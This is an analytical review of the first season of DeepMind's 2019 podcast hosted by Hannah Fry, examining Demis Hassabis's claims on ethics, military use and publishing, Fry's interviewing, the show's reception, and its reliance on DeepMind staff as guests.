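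Much of this answer doesn't address malicious use. Proofs and scans can help careful developers control their own systems, but a malicious user could ignore the proofs and remove the limits. Regulation is more relevant, as is his suggestion that researchers may have to reconsider publishing work with dangerous uses. He points to biology, where scientists, regulators and the public have spent decades agreeing on rules for research on viruses and gene editing.

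In DeepMind's transcript, he also says the company has "committed that we won't do certain applications", and gives military and surveillance uses as examples. This was broader than the policy of DeepMind's owner. According to DatacenterDynamics, the AI principles that Google published in 2018 ruled out weapons and surveillance that violated international norms. They did not rule out all work for armed forces.

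Google removed both of those promises on 4 February 2025. Hassabis defended the new principles in a post he co-wrote with James Manyika, a senior Google executive. They wrote that "democracies should lead in AI development", as Fortune (2025) reported, and that companies and governments with shared values should work together.

On 1 May 2026, the US Department of War (the Pentagon) named Google as one of eight companies with agreements on the use of AI on classified networks, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny*. By the end of August, two rival products had joined Gemini in the department's general AI portal, Vincent (2026) reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*. Biddle (2026) wrote in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* that contracts the news site The Intercept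 sued to obtain show a close relationship between the military and four AI companies, including Google.

Alex Turner, a safety researcher, fought the classified-network deal from inside Google DeepMind and then resigned. According to his *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, senior managers had insisted that Google would not give in, and Hassabis still insists that the company's principles "haven't changed". It is hard to see how that can be true of the 2018 list. An AI portal for office staff is very different from a weapon, and Google might have been able to offer such a portal under its old rules. But Hassabis told Fry's listeners that AI should not have military applications at all, and his company no longer keeps to that.

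Hassabis's remarks on publication have also dated. Fry says DeepMind is unusual in publishing its work, but Facebook, Microsoft and other parts of Google also published a great deal of AI research in 2019. When she asks whether publishing gives away an advantage, Hassabis replies that DeepMind has "always published everything we've done", that review by other scientists is the gold standard, and that a field moves faster when people share ideas. He says the best protection against competitors is to have moved on to the next idea by the time the last one is in print.

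In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had tightened its vetting of papers and could hold back strategically important work on generative AI for six months. The newspaper's sources said the company was protecting its lead over its rivals. In 2019 Hassabis had foreseen limits on publication for the sake of safety, but had dismissed competition as a reason for them.

### The technical lead, the public and optimism

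Fry asks whether other companies follow DeepMind on ethics and safety. Hassabis mentions the Partnership on AI, an industry group that DeepMind helped to found, and its grants to academic researchers. He then argues that influence requires a technical lead. Without one, he asks, "why would anyone listen to what you have to say on the ethics front"?

This argument has some merit, because people who build the most advanced systems see their faults first and can set an example. But every ambitious laboratory can use the same argument to justify going faster, and if they all do, each has less time to be careful. The argument also fits badly with his own example of biology, where regulators and members of the public helped set the rules without running the best laboratories. And being ahead does not stop a company from changing its mind, as Google did about weapons.

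Fry asks Hassabis whether DeepMind could manage without the public, and he says it is "really critical" that society as a whole discusses AI. He says most people cannot follow the technical details but can understand the consequences, and that society has to decide how to use the technology and how to share its benefits fairly. His examples of how to involve people are this podcast and a lecture series with the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences. Both inform the public, but he does not describe any way for people to reject a use of AI or overrule a company that disagrees with them.

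He expects climate change and inequality to get worse, and thinks solving them will take an enormous improvement in either human behaviour or technology. He is more optimistic about technology because politics gives him little hope for human behaviour, so he would try both but "double down" on technology. He also keeps a list of scientific problems whose solutions would help solve many others, including how to produce cheap, clean energy. Many poor countries lack fresh water because removing salt from seawater takes too much energy, so he thinks abundant energy would solve this "almost straight away".

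The water example is a good one, although someone would still have to pay for the plants and pipes. Inequality fits the argument less well, because a new technology can make a society richer without making it more equal. Hassabis himself says that society must make sure the benefits are fairly shared, which requires the political cooperation he has just said he sees little sign of. He also expects AI to be so beneficial only "if we build it in the right way" and deploy it for everyone's benefit.

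## Was it science communication, company outreach, or both?

Hassabis gave most of these answers in reply to short, plain questions. In DeepMind's transcript of the last episode, Fry asks what his PhD was in, how he will know when AGI is finished, and what people at DeepMind "actually mean" when they talk about using AI to solve everything. She mostly asks what a curious listener with no training would want to know, though as a mathematician she could have asked about the algorithms. DeepMind said the season was for such listeners.

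### Fry as an interviewer

Fry can be persistent. When Hassabis mentions his list of important scientific problems, she tells him to give her the list. He says he can't, so she asks for some of it, and he offers clean energy. She then asks where DeepMind fits in, and his answer is much more concrete. He hopes a system like AlphaZero might find, say, a battery that is 50 per cent more efficient, costs a tenth as much and lasts ten times as long. That is at least something people could later check, unlike a promise to solve everything.

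She also makes jokes, and the best one follows a story about raising money. Hassabis explains that around 2010 ordinary European investors wanted ten times their money back within three to five years. He needed people who would wait ten or twenty years for a thousandfold return, which to him meant Silicon Valley billionaires, but he and his co-founders knew nobody in California. They spent almost a year preparing to meet one who had been a strong junior chess player. Hassabis doesn't name him, but it was Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal. At a party after a conference, where hundreds of people were waiting to pitch ideas, Hassabis talked about chess instead. He said the game is so good because the bishop and the knight are worth about the same but have completely different powers. Thiel stopped to think, and invited the founders back the next day for half an hour.

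Fry jokes that getting money from billionaires is simple: you spend a year studying their interests, come up with a genius idea, "and away you go". Hassabis laughs and adds that you also need a good pitch. The joke makes it clear how few people could copy him, but it also ends the discussion of funding. A listener might have wanted to know what investors who hoped for a thousandfold return expected DeepMind to become.

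Fry's bluntest challenge to Hassabis is about bad actors. She tells him he can't stop them "mucking it up for everyone", then adds, "Or can you?", which leaves him room to disagree. When he strays from the point, she doesn't press him, and next asks whether other companies are following DeepMind's lead. The producers edited the interview, so they may have cut a follow-up.

Other claims also go unchallenged. Hassabis says that "whatever your question, the answer is AI", admits this is a little flippant, then defends it by saying that human intelligence built modern civilisation. But many questions, such as how to divide money or whom to release from prison, depend partly on what people value, so more intelligence would not settle them. Fry had warned in *Hello World* against handing such decisions to algorithms. Hassabis also calls DeepMind "a relatively small company" at one point and probably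 the biggest group of its kind in the world at another. Both could be true, since a large AI laboratory is still a small business, but DeepMind also belonged to one of the largest companies in the world.

### Her verdict, then and since

Fry ends the season with her own opinion. She says she is normally quite sceptical, has little time for "overly optimistic marketing talk", and likes to roll her eyes at futurists at technology conferences. But after twelve months at DeepMind, she has concluded that something special is happening in AI. She says that problems everyone thought were out of reach a few years ago are "tumbling one by one", at DeepMind and at other laboratories, and that researchers are also working on the ethical concerns. She therefore shares Hassabis's optimism that AI can be "a real positive force for good".

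Her reasons support the first half of this better than the second. AlphaGo and AlphaZero were good evidence that research was moving fast, and AlphaFold's later success supports her view. But fast research can still do harm, and people working on a danger may not deal with it in time. A sceptic's change of mind is also a very persuasive ending for a company's podcast. Fry was a freelance presenter, according to the podcast's Webby Awards entry, but DeepMind was paying for the programme. She may well have been sincere, and she does tell listeners not to just take her word for it.

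By December 2025 Fry sounded more urgent. StationLM's *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)* (2025) is a machine-made transcript of her interview with Legg, who gives a 50 per cent chance that by 2028 an AI system will be able to do the cognitive tasks people typically can. Fry asks whether this means "massive inequality", with people who have nothing left to offer the economy "completely left behind". Legg replies that there will be more wealth but that society needs to work out how to share it. He thinks a team of 100 software engineers might shrink to 20, and she asks about the other 80 and about graduates who are already finding it harder to get work. When he names jobs that seem safer, such as plumbing, she points out that this still "leaves a lot of people".

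In 2019, after Hassabis said that society must make sure the benefits are fair, Fry next asked whether he was optimistic about the future. The newer format probably explains some of the difference, because a 48-minute conversation with little narration leaves more room for follow-up questions. AI had also changed a great deal. Fry brings up March 2020, when experts were warning about the pandemic and people were still going to the pub, and asks Legg if he feels like those experts. She closes by saying that AGI is no longer "a distant thought experiment" and that there may not be time for slow reflection.

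Fry is still generous to her guest when she says Legg has "had a habit of being right". His best-known forecast, which he says he has held since 2009, is for 2028, so it can't yet count as a success.

Fry took up a darker question in her BBC Two series *The Future* in October 2026. The Irish Times headlined its review, *The Future with Hannah Fry on BBC Two* (2026), with the question of whether AI could do to people what people did to gorillas when they put them in zoos. Researchers who worry about losing control of AI often make this comparison, because gorillas are stronger than humans but their future depends on what the cleverer species decides. The headline doesn't show how Fry answers the question, but it contrasts sharply with DeepMind's advice in 2019 to forget about superintelligent robots.

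### Reception

Rivera-Quinones's review for the AMS in October 2019 seems to be the fullest published response to the season. She most enjoyed the many analogies that connect AI with human experience and with other fields, and she calls the series "a great way to make AI research more accessible". Her three favourite episodes cover neuroscience, practical uses and ethics, and her summaries show that she understood some fairly subtle points, including why fairness is hard to measure.

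This is good evidence that the explanations worked for one listener. But she has a doctorate in mathematics, was "extremely excited" about the podcast when it launched, and was writing for other mathematicians, so she wasn't quite the beginner DeepMind had in mind. Her review doesn't criticize the series or mention who paid for it, although it quotes DeepMind's reasons for making it.

The other signs of success come mostly from DeepMind. In its text for the trailer, the company says that Apple Podcasts selected the season as "New and Noteworthy". This helps people find a new programme, but it is an editor's recommendation and doesn't show how many people listened or what they learned. DeepMind also calls the season "award-nominated" without naming the award, probably meaning the British Podcast Awards. RadioToday's *Nominations revealed for British Podcast Awards 2020* (2020) lists the podcast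 among six nominees for Best Branded Podcast, alongside series from the publisher Penguin and the charity Marie Curie. More than 50 judges chose the nominees across all categories. The podcast presumably didn't win, since DeepMind would surely have called it "award-winning" if it had.

The award category is also relevant, because a branded podcast is one that an organisation makes to draw attention to itself, though it can still be useful to listeners. The show won in a similar category two years later, according to Lovie Awards' *Best Branded Podcast or Segment* (2022). The winning team, which made the second season, included DeepMind's head of creative and marketing. The 2019 credits don't mention anyone from marketing.

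DeepMind doesn't seem to have published listener figures for the first season. Its press release for the second calls the podcast "chart-topping" but doesn't identify the chart. More recent figures cover the whole show, which had 47 episodes by June 2026. Podnews, a podcasting newsletter, gives it an average of 4.9, presumably out of 5, from 1,563 ratings. In ten days of June 2026 it ranked between 33rd and 70th among science podcasts on Apple's British chart, according to My Podcast Data. People who dislike a podcast often stop listening without rating it, and it's impossible to tell from these figures how many of the ratings are for the 2019 episodes.

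The season found some use in teaching. KI-Campus, a German online platform for learning about AI, lists the eight-part series among its podcasts. The listing shows that someone thought the series worth recommending, but it uses DeepMind's own description and so doesn't explain why.

### Who spoke, and what nobody asked

DeepMind's show notes list 23 interviewees across the eight episodes. Hassabis appears in four episodes, and Kavukcuoglu and Hadsell in three each. Twenty of the interviewees worked for DeepMind. The other three were Pearse Keane, the eye doctor, and Matthew Sadler and Natasha Regan, the chess players.

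All three outsiders had ties to the company. Keane had worked with DeepMind on the eye-scan system he was describing. Hassabis wrote the introduction to Sadler and Regan's book, according to the notes on My Podcast Data. Sadler and Regan were good choices for explaining the work, since few people knew AlphaZero's chess better. But the season had no guest whose job was to regulate, report on or criticise AI companies, and none from a rival laboratory.

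This leaves Fry as the only person in the season who could challenge DeepMind from outside, and in the last episode she leaves out two obvious subjects, one of which is Google. In a passage after Fry's verdict, Hassabis himself brings up the sale and says he sold the company because it would speed up the science. She doesn't ask who would decide if Google wanted something that DeepMind did not. The later dispute over military work showed how much this question mattered.

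The other is patient data. In July 2017 the Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces British data protection law, ruled that the Royal Free hospital trust in London had broken the law when it gave DeepMind the records of about 1.6 million patients. The records were for testing Streams, an app that warns hospital staff about acute kidney injury. The ruling was against the trust, which was legally responsible for the records, but DeepMind admitted making mistakes.

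Streams didn't use AI, so there is a reasonable case for leaving this out of a series about AI research. But the fifth episode presents DeepMind's work with Moorfields, another National Health Service hospital, on a system that learned from patients' scans. Listeners deciding whether to welcome that work had good reason to want to know how an earlier partnership had gone wrong. The episode's notes link to DeepMind's posts and Moorfields' announcement, but not to the ruling. The subject was also topical, because DeepMind's health team moved to Google the week the last episode came out.

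DeepMind answered part of this criticism in advance. In the launch post, Fildes and Christie acknowledge that many organisations work on AI and that the series "mostly features our own staff". They say this was a practical decision that made it easier to record interviews and test ideas, and they ask listeners whether to look beyond DeepMind in future.

They are open about the choice, and the reason is believable for a first podcast. But it explains why they featured 20 members of staff better than it explains why they featured no critics. DeepMind is in London, where plenty of academics and journalists study technology companies, and Hassabis tells Fry that the company talks "all the time" to the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford. Interviewing one critic would have added little work to a year of production.

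The reading lists are a stronger defence, because they send listeners to the work of OpenAI, a direct competitor, and to outside projects on heart disease, firefighting and wildlife. For the ethics episode, DeepMind links to ProPublica's investigation and to a spoken-word piece by Joy Buolamwini, a researcher and campaigner, about AI systems that fail to recognise prominent black women. A company interested only in praise would hardly have chosen these two pieces, but both are about other organisations' systems, and probably only a minority of listeners opened the links.

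DeepMind's wording also divides credit and blame unevenly. Fildes and Christie hope to convey the excitement of AI research along with questions that "the whole field is wrestling with". The trailer text uses the same phrase, then names AlphaGo and AlphaFold as breakthroughs. A listener could easily come away associating the successes with DeepMind and the difficulties with AI in general, although bias and safety are problems for everyone.

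The season was both science communication and outreach, and for much of its four hours the two aims don't conflict. DeepMind wanted to explain how AlphaZero learns, and listeners wanted to understand it. On DeepMind's page for the podcast, Hassabis expresses both aims, saying he hopes it will give people a better understanding of AI and a feeling for how "exhilarating" it is. The season is much weaker when the subject is DeepMind itself, its owner or its mistakes, where the two aims conflict.

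### The wider coverage of AI

Listeners in Britain were already hearing a lot from the AI industry through the news. *An Industry-Led Debate*, a 2018 study by Brennen, Howard and Nielsen for the Reuters Institute at Oxford, examined 760 articles about AI published by six British news outlets in the first eight months of that year. Nearly 60 per cent of the articles were about companies' products, announcements or initiatives. A third of the people and organisations quoted or cited came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities and about six times as many as from government.

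The season's proportion of industry voices was far higher, at 20 out of 23, and all 20 were from one company. The comparison is a little unfair, because people expect a news outlet to look for independent sources and a company's podcast to feature the company. But the season still gave more time to the kind of speaker the public already heard most.

However, an article about a new product rarely explains how the product learned to do anything, while the season spent most of its time on such explanations. Brennen and colleagues also found that the coverage often presented AI as the solution to public problems and included little about the debates over its effects. The season sometimes presented AI this way too, especially in Hassabis's remarks on energy and water, but it gave a whole episode to ethics and part of another to safety.

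### Later seasons

In January 2022 DeepMind released a second season of nine episodes, based on more than 30 interviews, and Fildes, Yousif and colleagues thanked listeners for their feedback on the first. The opening episode, on AlphaFold, has three guests from outside DeepMind, as many as the entire first season. Two worked for a charity that develops drugs for neglected diseases and one for the University of Portsmouth. The episodes on language and cooperation again had only DeepMind guests.

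A third season followed in 2024. By then the show consisted of long filmed conversations, usually with one guest. Many guests were senior people at Google DeepMind, including Jeff Dean, its chief scientist, and Anca Dragan, who led its AI safety work and appeared in the episode *AI Safety...Ok Doomer*. Google DeepMind now advertises the podcast with the words "No hype. No spin". Fry was still presenting it in 2026, when one episode marked the tenth anniversary of AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol.
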